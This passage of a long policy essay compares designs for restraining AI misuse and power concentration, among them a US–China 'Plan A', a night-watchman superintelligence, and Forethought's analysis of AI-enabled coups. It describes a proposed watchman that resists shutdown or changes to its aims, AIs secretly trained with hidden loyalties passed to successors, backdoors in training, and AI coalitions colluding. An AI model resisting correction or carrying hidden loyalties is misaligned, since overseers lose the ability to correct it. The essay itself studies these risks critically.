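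Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that stopping first would hurt America less than it seems, because Chinese companies rely heavily on American progress and would slow down too. This is plausible while China is behind, but less so as it catches up.

After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios. China calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", and the next exchange was due by November. A direct channel could help the two governments explain an accident before it became a crisis, but it is a much smaller step than allowing Chinese inspectors into OpenAI's data centres.

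### What people could do with AI

People everywhere could use AI from the leading companies during the slowdown, but their privacy would depend on the task. The transparency plan has three levels. At one level, AIs that do AI research would stay inside the development centres under strict controls. At another, AIs that design robots or study dangerous viruses could work for customers, but the data centre would have to keep records of what they do, which safety researchers could examine.

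Most other uses, such as legal advice or ordinary conversation, could be completely private, with no record kept. But only models less capable than the best would offer this privacy, and they would still refuse dangerous requests and use classifiers to catch misuse. Users of the strongest models would have to accept that the company might keep their conversations.

The data centres would run only approved models, and nobody outside them could have a copy of the most capable ones. This would close the gap that open-weight models leave in today's safeguards, but dissidents would also lose the ability to avoid restrictions by running such models themselves. Kokotajlo considers most misuse by individuals manageable, with the exception of biological weapons, so Plan A would still need many of the defences Buterin recommends.

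Plan A is much vaguer about whose orders an assistant would follow. The supplement says that today's assistants normally obey their users, but that in a crisis the company or the government holds the real power. The authors hope that competition will encourage companies to give users firmer control, and that people under a dictatorship can use assistants from abroad. They don't explain what would happen if the dictator blocked foreign assistants, or if both governments told every company to refuse the same request. *Additional research for Plan A* lists how American society would be governed under advanced AI among the questions the authors are especially uncertain about.

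### Who controls the AI of 2040

Around 2040 in the scenario, once researchers are very sure that AI is aligned, people give it control of what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer" of government. Presidents and other leaders still make everyday policy, but aligned AIs have final authority over the most dangerous powers. If a president tried to launch nuclear missiles during a coup, the AI controlling the missiles would refuse.

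The AIs might then begin to develop superintelligence, or wait until they were certain it was safe, even if that took until 2100. Alexander expects countries either to give AIs the country's values or to let companies and individuals choose the values. He expects the AIs to bargain over any conflicts. This resembles Krier's bargaining between personal agents, except that Krier would keep humans in control of the state's power to use force. In a comment on *AI 2040*, one of its authors says people should mostly be handing decisions to AI by the scenario's epilogue. The same author admits making AI good enough at philosophy for this may be very difficult.

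The group's earlier *AI 2027* was less hopeful about sharing power. It has a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending, and its authors recommended neither. In the slowdown ending, a small committee controls the leading American AI, and the United States and China use an AI they built together to enforce a treaty. Plan A replaces the committee with many companies in many countries and opens their research to the public. But machines still get the final say over the use of force in 2040. If the machines were wrong about something important, their decisions could be very hard to reverse, because they would control the weapons people might use to stop them.

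If the AIs always acted together, this arrangement would be close to a single superintelligence enforcing the peace. Several independent AIs might check each other, but they could also block each other in an emergency. Plan A relies mainly on getting alignment right before the handover, and people would have spent the previous ten years keeping open the option to wait.

### Government by two countries

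*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no real procedure for making decisions. The plan explains in detail how the two governments would watch each other, but not what would happen if they disagreed about what they saw. *Total research transparency would be nice* describes openness as the main way to decide on rules. Each side would see the other's research, raise any objections and perhaps agree to ban something.

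With only two members, there can be no majority, so the default determines what happens when they disagree. If research is legal until both governments agree to ban it, either can protect a dangerous project, but if it is illegal until both approve it, either can block the other's progress or demand a favour in return for approval. The common ceiling seems to follow the stricter rule, which requires joint approval, since neither government may raise it alone. For experiments beneath the ceiling, “AI 2040: Plan A” seems to describe something closer to the looser rule, which allows research unless both agree to ban it.

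Other countries would have much less influence. Kokotajlo says the agreement would eventually include every country with a major AI programme or an important part of the chip supply chain, and that each would regulate its own companies, with no single global regulator. But Alexander describes these countries as observers who "sort-of-but-not-really" vote. They would follow the rules in return for access to AI, data centres on their territory and a share of the wealth. He considers even this more generous than necessary, because no other country could do much with AI by itself. He may be right about the technology, but the arrangement would leave most of humanity dependent on two governments keeping their promises.

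Companies might lose their independence too. A reader of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* announcement argues that if politicians believed in superintelligence, the American government would probably take over the AI companies, because voters already distrust them and presidential candidates would compete to offer the simplest solution. The reader also doubts that any government would sign a treaty about such a powerful technology and then leave it to private companies. If this is right, the many companies that were supposed to spread power could become two national projects.

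“AI 2040: Plan A” relies on the rivalry between the two countries to protect everyone else. If an American company secretly trained its AI to favour the president, Chinese monitors could expose it, and American monitors could do the same to a Chinese company. The transparency plan acknowledges that this would fail if both governments agreed to keep the secret. The governments would still compete over many things, but each might want to stop its own citizens and all the smaller countries from challenging it, and they could help each other do that.

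## One superintelligence limited to keeping the peace: the night-watchman proposal

Under Plan A, two governments watch each other, and everyone else depends on them neither falling out nor conspiring. The most centralised design would give their job to one superintelligence that keeps the peace and leaves everything else to people and their own AIs. David Dalrymple, who came up with the flexHEG chip locks, called such a system a "night watchman" in a 2022 tweet quoted in *«Boundaries» for formalizing an MVP morality*. He wrote that everyone can have their own AI "if and only if" this system is in place, because it would stop them from going to war.

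The fullest account is *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (ASI means artificial superintelligence), a 2025 post by an alignment researcher. The researcher had spent a week at Forethought, a research organisation, asking what people should do with AI once they can align it, but Forethought doesn't endorse the proposal. After writing the post, the researcher learned that Dalrymple and the technologist Eric Drexler had been thinking about a very similar idea in 2022.

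The night-watchman proposal is meant for a situation in which the United States and China are racing to develop AI, AI will go from helping people to far surpassing them within a year or two, and engineers have more or less worked out how to make AIs they can trust. If many people have powerful AI, one of them may release a virus. If only a few do, a country that is falling behind may start a nuclear war to avoid being dominated. The watchman would guard against both.

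### The watchman's duties

The watchman's first duty is to prevent invasions, genocide and large-scale bioterrorism. Countries would still deal with ordinary murders and disputes themselves. If Russia prepared to invade Poland, the watchman would tell the Russian government that it had seen the preparations and that the attack would fail. The author expects Russia to back down. If it didn't, the watchman would destroy its weapons without injuring anyone.

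Another superintelligence would be the greatest threat to this arrangement, so the watchman would either block the training of possible rivals or audit them to make sure they wouldn't do anything it exists to prevent. It would also keep improving itself, or build stronger successors with the same aims, so that it could safely allow other AIs to become more capable. It might fund this by earning money in the ordinary economy. It would resist attempts to shut it down or change its aims unless they followed a procedure its founders had agreed in advance.

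The remaining duties are meant to stop people from settling permanent questions too early. The proposal gives the example of an imaginary treaty in 1700 in which England gave the other great powers all of Canada in exchange for the rest of the Milky Way. Nobody today would feel bound by it, because the signatories didn't speak for later generations or understand what they were giving away. The watchman would therefore stop any country from sending out probes to occupy a large part of space before humanity had decided how to share it. It would also guard against permanent dictatorship enforced by AI, and against underhanded negotiation, such as an American threat to draw pictures of Muhammad unless Muslim countries signed a deal.

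One reader fairly complains that governments would find these extra duties very hard to accept. Satellites can detect an army at a border, but deciding whether a negotiator has gone too far takes judgement, and the pictures in the author's example would be legal in the United States. The duty to prevent permanent dictatorship is even harder to accept, because a one-party government whose signature the plan needs would have to let a machine judge its political system. Another reader suggests a narrower guardian that acts only against self-replicating weapons, such as viruses, and powerful self-improving AI.

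### Agreeing on the orders

The major powers would first negotiate a document setting out the watchman's duties, much like the specifications AI companies write for how their models should behave. They would then watch the training closely enough to be sure that the system was learning the agreed rules and that nobody had hidden a backdoor in it. The author thinks a process about half this good is realistic, and that the powers would mostly trust the result.

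Taiwan is the obvious obstacle to agreement. The author would regret an exemption that let China invade Taiwan, but thinks China might not sign without one. The model for this compromise is the US Constitution, whose framers compromised over the slave trade because every state preferred a flawed union to none. The precedent is uncomfortable because enslaved people had no say in that compromise, and the conflict over slavery ended in a civil war that a watchman might have been obliged to stop.

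Some cases will be unclear however carefully the founders write the rules. A court-like panel of humans, AIs or both could settle them. The watchman could also predict what a named panel would agree on, which is faster than convening the panel, and people could test the predictions by putting a random sample of cases to a real panel. A third option is for the watchman to work out a fair bargain between the powers in proportion to their strength, but this would give small countries very little.

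### A personal AI that trains a stronger one

Suppose the owner of a small drug company asks her AI assistant for better protein designs. The assistant decides it needs a more capable system and starts training one on computers it rents in 30 data centres across four countries. She means no harm, and the assistant is trying to do what she wants.

The watchman first has to notice that 30 modest rentals belong to one project. No single data centre's records would show this, so the watchman needs records from every data centre, or chips that keep a joint count, as flexHEG processors would.

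The watchman then has to decide whether the new system could become a rival. Suppose that, on an invented scale of ability, the watchman scores 100 and considers anything below 60 safe. It can ignore a project expected to reach 40. If the new system might reach 75, the watchman can forbid the training or supervise it. Since nobody can predict a system's ability exactly, the watchman might let training continue until the system reaches 60 and examine it then. If the watchman later improves to 150 and raises its limit in proportion, to 90, the owner can finish her project.

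If the watchman decides to intervene, it would presumably start with a warning, as it would with Russia. The owner could tell her assistant to stop or accept an audit. If training continued, the watchman could have the data centres cut off the computers, or disable the computers itself. The post describes no appeal for someone in her position, since its procedure for unclear cases is meant mainly for disputes between countries. Giving her the right to a review by a human panel while training is paused would have little downside and might save her company.

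The case becomes much harder if the assistant finds a way to train its successor on a few computers at home. The watchman would then have to monitor homes, or the assistants themselves.

### How closely it would have to watch

The author wants surveillance to be as unintrusive as possible and guesses that even bioterrorism won't be very hard to detect. In the comments, one reader suggests inspectors who look only for self-replicating weapons. They could search more widely than the police if they never reported anything else. Engineers could erase an AI inspector's memory after each search, whereas a human inspector would remember any affair or political meeting she discovered. Another reader replies that people would have no reason to believe the searches were only for weapons, and that governments would be tempted to use them for other purposes.

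Erasure would help if outsiders could confirm it. This is feasible with a simple inspection system on sealed hardware, but much harder with a superintelligence that understands its own workings better than its auditors do. A watchman that received only the inspectors' reports would therefore be safer than one that saw everything itself.

The watchman must also monitor more if catastrophes are easier to cause. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), a later proposal for policing settlements around other stars, suggests that monitoring every large industrial facility might be necessary. On Earth, monitoring only large facilities would miss a small biology laboratory. Tracking DNA orders and laboratory equipment might find it, but if somebody could make a weapon from household materials, the watchman would need something close to Bostrom's "High-tech Panopticon".

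### Nozick's minimal state

The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who defended a "night-watchman" or minimal state in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Such a state protects people from violence, theft and fraud, enforces contracts, and does nothing else. Anarchists object that even this state violates people's rights. Nozick tried to show that it could grow out of a free market in protection without violating anyone's rights.

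He begins with people who have no government and hire agencies to protect them. If one agency usually wins its conflicts, clients of the others have a reason to join it, which an article in Mises Wire calls a "cascading" process. Agencies that keep fighting without a clear winner may merge to avoid the cost. Even agencies that always agree may merge because it is more efficient (Essential Scholars, 2023). Each route leads to one dominant agency in a region.

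The dominant agency then stops outsiders from enforcing their own rights by methods it considers unreliable. This makes it an "ultraminimal state", which controls the use of force but protects only its paying clients. Because outsiders can no longer defend themselves freely, the agency owes them compensation. It can provide this by protecting them too, which makes it a minimal state.

The step about compensation is shaky. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy*, it assumes that people may sometimes infringe another person's rights without consent if they compensate that person. Elsewhere in his book, Nozick treats consent as essential even where compensation is available.

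### Whether personal AIs would follow the same path

If Nozick's argument applied to personal AIs, distributing them widely would eventually produce a single protector anyway, and people would do better to agree on its limits beforehand. Some of his reasoning applies to them. Users will prefer an assistant that wins disputes, and a successful company can copy its assistant for a billion new clients much faster than a security firm can hire guards.

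But Nozick's agencies use force, while today's assistants mostly advise, negotiate and write software. Someone whose assistant loses an argument over a contract still has police protection. The comparison would be closer if assistants controlled robots or cyber weapons and states could no longer restrain them. Even then, open-weight models would slow the shift to one provider as long as they stayed only months behind the leading models.

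*Note on Anarchy, State, and Utopia* objects that Nozick takes territorial boundaries for granted, although clients of different agencies could come into conflict over any distance. Two AI assistants on different continents can have a dispute within a second. Without territory to divide, rival protectors might stay mixed together everywhere, or one might come to dominate the whole world at once.

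The economist Murray Rothbard made a more basic criticism in Mises Daily's *Robert Nozick and the Immaculate Conception of the State*, which examines Nozick's argument stage by stage and rejects it. In his alternative, as Libertarianism.org's essay on *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* explains, customers would choose only agencies that had agreed with their competitors on how to settle disputes. The agencies could share arbitrators and suppress outlaws together while remaining separate businesses, so no state would have to emerge. Telephone companies similarly connect calls to each other's customers without merging.

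Rothbard convincingly challenges the claim that one agency must win, and Krier's bargaining agents could work much as Rothbard describes. His argument is less reassuring about catastrophes, because the agencies would have to find and stop an outlaw before a virus spread, and arbitration afterwards would be useless.

Nozick's argument also can't make a night-watchman superintelligence legitimate, because it depends on the state arising from people's choices to hire protectors. A few governments would create the watchman on behalf of billions of people who had never hired it.

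### Earlier versions of the idea

According to an attendee's recollection in the blog post *The Sysop and the Cassandra* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a "Sysop" (system operator) in a talk at a Foresight Institute conference in about 2001. The Sysop would be a superintelligence with absolute control that would enforce safety and prevent rogue AIs.

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, Goertzel (2011) proposed a more limited guardian. His AI Nanny would be about as far above humans as humans are above apes, and it would have access to worldwide surveillance and control a huge number of robots. It would block technologies that threatened its work and avoid actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about them. It would also help abolish disease and scarcity, so its job would be much broader than a night watchman's.

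The Nanny would hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a figure Goertzel calls somewhat arbitrary. Until then, it would be strongly inhibited from rapidly increasing its own intelligence. Goertzel thinks it is very hard to keep an AI's goals stable while it radically redesigns itself, and the Nanny avoids most of this problem. The 2025 watchman has to solve it, because it must keep improving. Otherwise, it would have to hold every other AI back permanently. The Nanny is therefore safer in one respect but more restrictive.

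*Nanny AI* reports an objection from Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, two writers on AI safety. They argue that building a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of building a fully "Friendly" AI, one that reliably acts for humanity's good. A reader of the 2025 post concludes that people who had solved alignment might as well build an AI to make everyone flourish. But governments that could never agree on what flourishing is might still agree to ban invasions.

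Dalrymple tried to define the watchman's job mathematically. Every citizen, human or AI, has boundaries, such as the limits of a person's body. A citizen scores zero if nobody violates their boundaries and they have a basic share of natural resources, and less than zero otherwise. The watchman tries to make the lowest score as high as possible. According to an account of Dalrymple's wider plan quoted in *«Boundaries» for formalizing an MVP morality*, such a system could protect people from violence and pandemics but probably not from cancer, which develops inside the boundary.

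Suppose searching 1,000 homes would lower each resident's score to −1 but prevent an attack that would leave one person at −100. The watchman would search, because −1 is better than −100. Nozick would object, since he thought nobody may violate one person's rights even to prevent more violations of other people's. Dalrymple's rule would also give the watchman no reason to protect everyone else if one person were already at −100 and nobody could help her, because the lowest score would stay the same either way. The watchman would need a further rule, such as raising the next-lowest score.

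### What replaces war as a last resort

According to the 2025 post, the watchman would lock in almost nothing, because it would keep the peace and leave larger decisions until humanity was wiser. Countries could even form a world government, as long as nobody forced them to.

One reader objects that the possibility of war if talks fail affects the agreements countries reach today, even when nobody fights. Kenkel and Schram (2023) explain that in standard models where the only outcomes are war and peace, states with private reasons to expect success in war get more from peaceful bargaining. A ban on war removes this advantage, and something else has to determine what happens when talks fail.

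Suppose a strong country and a weak one both want an unclaimed mineral field worth 100 units. The strong country would have a 70% chance of winning a war for it, and each side would lose 10 units by fighting. War is therefore worth 60 units to the strong country and 20 to the weak one. A peaceful deal avoids the combined loss of 20 units, and if they share that saving equally, they divide the field 70–30. The table compares this deal with two rules a watchman might enforce.

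| What happens if talks fail | Value to the strong country | Value to the weak country | Likely split |
|---|---|---|---|
| They fight | 60 | 20 | 70–30 |
| Nobody may use the field | 0 | 0 | 50–50 |
| The first to arrive keeps it | 70 | 10 | 80–20 |

The last row assumes that the strong country has an 80% chance of arriving first and that each side loses 10 units in the race. Both rules prevent war, but one helps the weak country and the other hurts it. The watchman can't postpone the choice, because allowing anyone to take the field is in effect choosing the last rule.

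The reader thinks existing property rights without war might be a reasonable starting point on Earth, but sees no equivalent for space. Even on Earth, this would freeze borders where they were when the watchman began operating. A country that had just lost territory to an invader could no longer fight to get it back. The founders would have to settle at least some of these questions before launch, and a power that expected to lose out might refuse to sign.

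### Whether the watchman could be impartial

Another reader compares the proposal to the United States acting as the world's policeman while promising to respect other countries' sovereignty. A watchman might do better by making promises it couldn't break, judging disputes impartially, or using its powers only for their stated purpose.

The reader doubts the first two advantages. Governments could already make stronger commitments than they do, and the reader suspects they don't know what they want to commit to. Governments could also find fairly neutral human judges, but powerful states have rarely deferred to such judges. Even a perfectly aligned AI might not be a better judge, because "impartial" has no agreed meaning in a dispute like the one over Taiwan. If China sent police officers there to arrest people, as another reader imagines, governments would disagree about whether it was law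 enforcement or an invasion.

Training the watchman to keep the peace might also give it unintended views on other subjects, such as politics. One reader points to emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour changes its behaviour much more widely. Training on good behaviour could have a similar effect.

The third advantage is more promising. A human official who searches private messages for signs of bioweapons may later use what they read against a rival, while an AI could lack any motive to do so. The watchman is therefore more credible as an enforcer of a few precise rules than as a judge of fairness.

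### Who could change its orders

The proposal would let the major powers amend the watchman's duties, or retire it, by consensus. The post argues that the rules shouldn't name the United States and China, because either might be unimportant in a century. It compares naming them to being bound today by an old treaty that gave the Vatican great power.

Leaving out the names doesn't remove the problem, because somebody must still define "major power". Indonesia and Pakistan are among the five most populous countries but not among the five largest economies. A definition based on armies might make little sense once the watchman had banned war. If the watchman applied a vague definition, it would help decide who could change its orders.

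Consensus also makes mistakes hard to correct. If five powers each had an independent 80% chance of accepting a sensible amendment, all five would accept it only about a third of the time. A simple majority would make correction easier, but three powers could then turn the watchman against the other two. Founders could require consensus to add a duty and a smaller majority to remove one, so that the watchman's authority would be easier to reduce than to expand. But a majority that wanted to invade another country could then remove the duty to prevent invasions.

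Forethought is more open about permanence. Its 2026 proposal would put a nightwatchman on every probe that leaves the solar system, and it calls this a "lock-in event". If the rules were too broad or too hard to change, they could block moral progress, and if they were too easy to change, people might rewrite them for bad purposes. Forethought also suggests the nightwatchmen could eventually switch themselves off. On Earth, an expiry date would limit the harm from a bad rule, but rivals might spend the final years preparing for war.

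### Two watchmen, or one with separate branches

If the United States and China couldn't trust one system, each could build its own. The author imagines a Chinese watchman overseeing the United States and its allies while an American one oversees everybody else. But if China moved to invade Taiwan, the American watchman might try to stop the invasion and the Chinese one might try to stop the American watchman. The author leaves this problem open. The main reason for expecting peace to be easy to keep is that the watchman would be far stronger than any other AI, and that wouldn't be true if there were two of similar strength.

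One reader prefers several watchmen, each with a completely separate territory, so that people could move to the territory they liked. This would protect dissidents better than a single world authority, but a virus could spread from the most permissive territory to all the others.

The other main variant divides one watchman into three branches, like those of the US government. One AI would decide what to do, another would check that the decision was within the rules, and a third would carry it out. This looks more promising, because the checking AI could be simpler than the others and people might understand it better. But the third AI would still control the weapons, so the other two would need a way to disable those weapons. Agreement among all three might also come too late in an emergency. If the threat were a virus, the founders could let the third AI isolate a laboratory at once and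 require approval for anything more.

In another version of the proposal, the watchman has no weapons and relies on diplomacy. It could warn governments of attacks, propose compromises and show aggressors why they would lose. Governments could try this version first at much less risk, but it couldn't stop Nielsen's cultist unless a police force acted on its warnings.

### Overwhelming force

The founders would have to give the watchman enough force to defeat any of them, and they couldn't take that force back if the watchman resisted. That force would stop a large country from leaving the agreement, a possibility that weakens both chip locks and Plan A. But the amendment procedure would work only if the watchman complied with it.

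Dalrymple accepted that a single failure of the watchman could be final. If the chance of such a failure were 0.1% a year, it would be about 2% over 20 years and 18% over the 200 years Goertzel allowed for his Nanny. To keep the risk below 1% over 200 years, the yearly chance would have to be about 0.005%. Using the watchman for only a short time would therefore reduce the danger considerably, if something safer were ready to replace it.

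No human would control the watchman after its launch, so no president could order it to arrest opponents. Anyone who wanted to control it would have to corrupt its training, hide a backdoor in it or take over the procedure for amending its rules. A country with a large enough lead might also launch its own watchman without asking anyone, as one reader expects, and write the rules to suit itself.

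Several readers think that even a night-watchman that worked as intended would be too dangerous. One writes that a global monopoly on violence is alarmingly close to global authoritarianism and, like Buterin, would prefer to speed up defensive technology. Forethought expects engineers will probably be able to build provably secure AI with a precisely limited job. But it says it would probably oppose its own proposal without strong guarantees that the nightwatchmen would enforce only their narrow code.

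## Whether the common layer becomes a single controller

The seven designs differ in who sets the rules, how early they can catch a plot, how much force they need and how somebody could abuse them.

| Design | Who sets the rules | When it can catch a plot | Force it needs | Most worrying abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buterin's defensive technology | Mostly nobody, since engineers publish open designs | Late, once a virus is in the air or the sewers | None | One supplier of sensors and updates spies on everyone |
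| Krier's law in every assistant | Legislatures and courts | Early, when a user asks for help | Police, to suppress lawless assistants | A government passes bad laws that every assistant obeys |
| AI companies' safeguards | Each company | Early, but only on its own products | None | A company blocks its critics or keeps the unrestricted model for its friends |
| Bengio's laboratories | Member democracies, by negotiation | When an assistant with a guardrail proposes an action | Possibly a defensive superintelligence in each country | A member uses defensive AI to attack |
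| Chip locks | Several key-holders | During a large training run | Little for locked chips, but state pressure against unlocked ones | Key-holders demand favours for their signatures |
| Plan A | The American and Chinese governments | During development, through inspections | Threats to destroy data centres | The two governments combine against everyone else |
| Night watchman | The major powers, by consensus | Before an attack, if it watches widely enough | More than any country has | Somebody corrupts its training, and nobody can overpower it |

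The designs lower in the table can generally restrain more attackers, including governments, but they would also do more harm in the wrong hands. A critic can argue that this tradeoff is unavoidable.

### The argument from superior force

A layer that can stop every user must be stronger than any coalition of users, including those who run governments. Somebody has to direct the layer, and that person or group could defeat everyone else and rule them. This argument assumes only that the layer works, whereas Nozick's dominant agency gets its position by competing for clients in a market.

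Each design conflicts with some part of the argument. Buterin denies that protection requires stopping anyone, since an air filter works however powerful the attacker is. Krier's scheme and the companies' safeguards don't need superior strength, because an assistant can stop a cultist by declining to help. Chip locks need only one kind of strength, so a key-holder with no army can halt a data centre. Bengio's network has no single director, and neither does Plan A before about 2040.

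*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* accepts that the layer would be stronger than any country. It defends this on the grounds that no human would direct the system after launch and that the system would aim only to keep the peace. This defence depends on whether training gives the system that aim.

In the argument, "stronger" can mean able to block a particular action or able to overpower an opponent in general. A locked door can stop a burglar who could beat the owner in a fight, but it doesn't give the owner power over the burglar. A layer needs only the first kind of strength to stop a lone user. But a government can attack the layer itself by seizing a key-holder, rewriting the law or bombing a laboratory, and a layer that has to survive all this needs many kinds of strength. The argument is therefore much more convincing against designs that restrain governments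 than against designs meant to stop Nielsen's cultist.

The superior force could also belong to a group. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) proposes an "AI Leviathan", a group of AIs with different goals that would cooperate to restrain any AI that turned malicious. The name comes from Thomas Hobbes, who used "Leviathan" for a power that alone may legitimately use violence. The proposal is modeled on the "reverse dominance hierarchy", in which the weaker members of a group combine against a would-be tyrant. The paper describes this as the best protection against an AI that is already malicious, but warns of collusion, concentrated power and system-wide failures.

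Collusion is the most serious of these dangers for a common layer. Suppose one power has 40% of the world's strength and four others have 15% each. Together, the four outweigh the largest by 60 to 40 and can restrain it. If one stays neutral, the other three still lead by 45 to 40. But if the largest power wins over one of the four by offering a share of the spoils, the pair leads by 55 to 45 and could rule the rest.

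### Armies that can refuse

Most stable countries have an army and police force stronger than any group of citizens, yet many of their citizens are free. Defenders of a strong layer can fairly point to this to show that superior force doesn't always produce a dictator. According to Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), one reason is that even dictators need soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. The paper adds that this check may not last, because sufficiently advanced AI could do all their jobs and be loyal to one person.

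Suppose an illegal order needs 1,000 officers to carry it out, and each has an independent 1% chance of refusing. If a single refusal were enough to stop the order, it would have a 0.004% chance of succeeding. If ten officers could carry it out with machines, the chance would be about 90%. Replacing people with obedient machines removes some protection, but the example exaggerates how much, because officers influence each other and a plot can survive some refusals. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

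Military AI might be loyal to one person openly or in secret. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a country hurriedly buys military robots during a crisis. Their developers train them to obey both the law and the head of state, but don't make clear which comes first, so the robots sometimes follow illegal orders. In another scenario, the head of an AI company replaces staff with obedient AIs and tells them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation passes the loyalty on to its successors, until armies are using AI that would help him take over. Researchers have already built demonstration models that hide their aims until they can act on them.

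A common layer would be an attractive place to hide such a loyalty. It would run almost everywhere, people would expect it to interfere with their plans, and it could block real attacks for years before it blocked resistance to a coup.

Forethought also worries about a small group having sole access to the most capable AI, even if nobody has tampered with it. The group could use it to plan a coup, design weapons or break into other people's military robots. This is an argument for spreading AI, but Forethought doesn't want to spread every ability. It would share AI's strategic advice widely, give hacking abilities first to people who protect important systems, and keep weapons research under several government bodies. It strongly opposes giving any dangerous ability to just one group. If nobody is supposed to have an ability, the safeguards must be very hard to remove, because anyone who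 removed them could be the only person with that ability.

Forethought's other recommendations would suit any layer that uses force. Outside auditors would check the AI's training data and code for hidden loyalties. No one person would command enough machines for a coup, and some orders would need approval from several officials. Autonomous weapons would have an off-switch that works even if the AI controlling them misbehaves. Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections, but expects many would-be plotters to act only if they see an easy opportunity. That seems right about opportunists, but it is less reassuring about someone who has planned a takeover for years.

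### States that are too weak or too strong

People can also lose their freedom without a strong common layer. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) uses Acemoglu and James Robinson's theory that liberty survives only in a "narrow corridor" between the "absent Leviathan", a state too weak to keep order or protect anyone's rights, and the "despotic Leviathan", a state too strong for society to restrain.

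*Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) used language models to place countries on this map. The Democratic Republic of the Congo comes out weak in both state and society, while Iran after 1979 and China after 1949 move towards domination by the state. Britain and the United States stay in the corridor as state and society grow stronger together. The results mostly match the labels in Acemoglu and Robinson's book, but the models may have learned those labels from their training data, so the match is only weak support for the theory.

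Bullock and colleagues say the corridor is narrow partly because officials and citizens both keep trying to gain power. New technology can also upset the balance. Factory work, for example, made mass protest easier to organise and harder to suppress, and democracies responded with social security and collective bargaining. AI could have the opposite effect if it replaced workers, since a strike achieves little when machines can do the strikers' jobs.

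Defenders of a strong layer fear the absent Leviathan, a state too weak to govern. If anyone can ask an AI to organise an insurgency, hide money or invent a false identity, a government may lose the ability to enforce any law. On this view, people who reject a common layer will still be dominated by whoever nearby has the most capable machines, and they will have no vote on who that is.

Opponents of any layer fear the despotic Leviathan, and they too have good reason. Police can't watch every street camera today, but AI could watch them all continuously at little cost. A government might introduce such surveillance to catch people making weapons and later use it for less serious offences. Bullock and colleagues warn that putting AI into government will leave decisions to very few people unless designers deliberately give others a say. They think free institutions can't survive such concentrated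 control.

Both sides may be right, but about different times. A layer strong enough for this year's assistants may be too weak for next year's, so it has to keep improving. The courts and voters who are supposed to control it might not keep up. A country could move from too little protection to too much without anyone deciding it should.

### Power only to forbid

One way to keep a strong common layer from ruling is to let it only block actions. It couldn't raise taxes, start a war or choose a school curriculum. If it made a mistake, someone would lose one option and keep all the others. Most people will never try to buy a pathogen, so a ban on buying one wouldn't restrict them in practice. Defenders can fairly say that such a layer would have much less power than any government has now.

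The common layer can become a single controller when it controls something people need. Suppose its operator must approve every large computing job, and a hospital runs one each week to read its scans. An official tells the hospital that approval would come faster if it supplied the names of patients injured at a protest. Losing the service would cost the hospital £1 million a week, and its lawyers think giving up the names would cost less, so it complies. The next week, the official asks it to dismiss a doctor who spoke to a newspaper. The operator is now using its power over computing jobs to give the hospital orders about other matters, although its official decisions are still only to approve or refuse those jobs.

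The operator can threaten to refuse, and so get the hospital to accept any demand that would harm it less than losing its computers. A power to forbid is therefore as great as the value of what it can forbid. An operator who could refuse only orders for smallpox DNA would have almost no power over the hospital.

*Cyber security and the Leviathan* (2022) describes a similar exchange in Hobbes's theory of government, in which citizens obey the sovereign in return for protection. Hobbes's citizens know they are making this bargain, but people who accept a layer that can only forbid actions may think they are giving up much less.

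Several rules would make such threats harder. The operator could be required to publish its list of forbidden actions and approve everything else within a day. A refused customer could appeal to a judge who could grant permission. These rules work well for ordinary computing jobs, which are easy to describe in advance. They are weaker for research on dangerous viruses, because the operator needs some freedom to judge each case and can use that freedom to ask for favours.

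The length of the list matters too. In 2022, Tesla had to recall driving software that rolled slowly through stop signs at empty junctions, a common habit it had learned from human drivers. Bullock and colleagues point out that legislators often expect police to overlook such things, and that perfect enforcement could freeze old laws in place. They add that automatic enforcement may also push legislators to repair bad laws. But when nearly everyone breaks some rule, an operator who can detect every offence can choose whom to punish. Limiting the list to actions that almost nobody takes avoids this problem.

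### Authority divided among several bodies

Dividing control of the layer prevents one corrupt official from misusing it alone. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* suggests, as a variation, one AI to prevent biological attacks, another to stop unsafe AI and a third to negotiate between countries. An AI that knew only about pathogens would be less useful to a dictator than one that did all three jobs.

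However, somebody still has to watch the people or machines in charge. In his economics Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz (2007) takes this problem from the Roman poet Juvenal, who thought it useless to have guards watch an unfaithful wife because nobody could trust the guards. A second set of guards would need a third to watch them, and so on for ever.

Hurwicz offers several ways to guard the guardians. Some people are honest, and if they also have enough power or respect, they can keep others honest. Voters can remove officials who tolerate corruption, so they act as the final guardians. Or three guards can watch each other in a circle. The first watches the treasure and the third guard, the second watches the first, and the third watches the second.

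The circle works only if being watched makes the guards behave. Suppose the treasure is worth 90 and each of the three guards earns 20 for honest work. If they steal it together, each gets 30, so they have a reason to collude. With a reward of 40 for reporting the others, each guard would earn more by reporting the theft than by joining it, but somebody outside the circle has to pay that reward.

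One of Hurwicz's examples shows how this can work. Members of an agency took bribes and passed a share to their supervisors, who passed a share to theirs. Senior judicial officials then set up a sting, and several people ended up in court. The officials didn't need to be unusually virtuous, because exposing the corruption helped their careers.

A layer in one country can have outsiders, such as voters, journalists and foreign governments, who could reward an honest guard or protect one from revenge. A worldwide layer stronger than every coalition has no such outsiders, so divided authority is least reliable there, where it is most needed. Divided authority can still help if some people keep enough independent power to resist the layer, but then the layer can't stop everyone.

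Hurwicz also insists on considering what people can do illegally. He argues that somebody may still gain by breaking the rules of an arrangement that economists sometimes call self-enforcing. They use that term when nobody gains by changing strategy alone, but they count only legal strategies. In a voting system for key-holders, for example, nobody may gain by changing their own vote, but one of them may still gain by stealing another's key.

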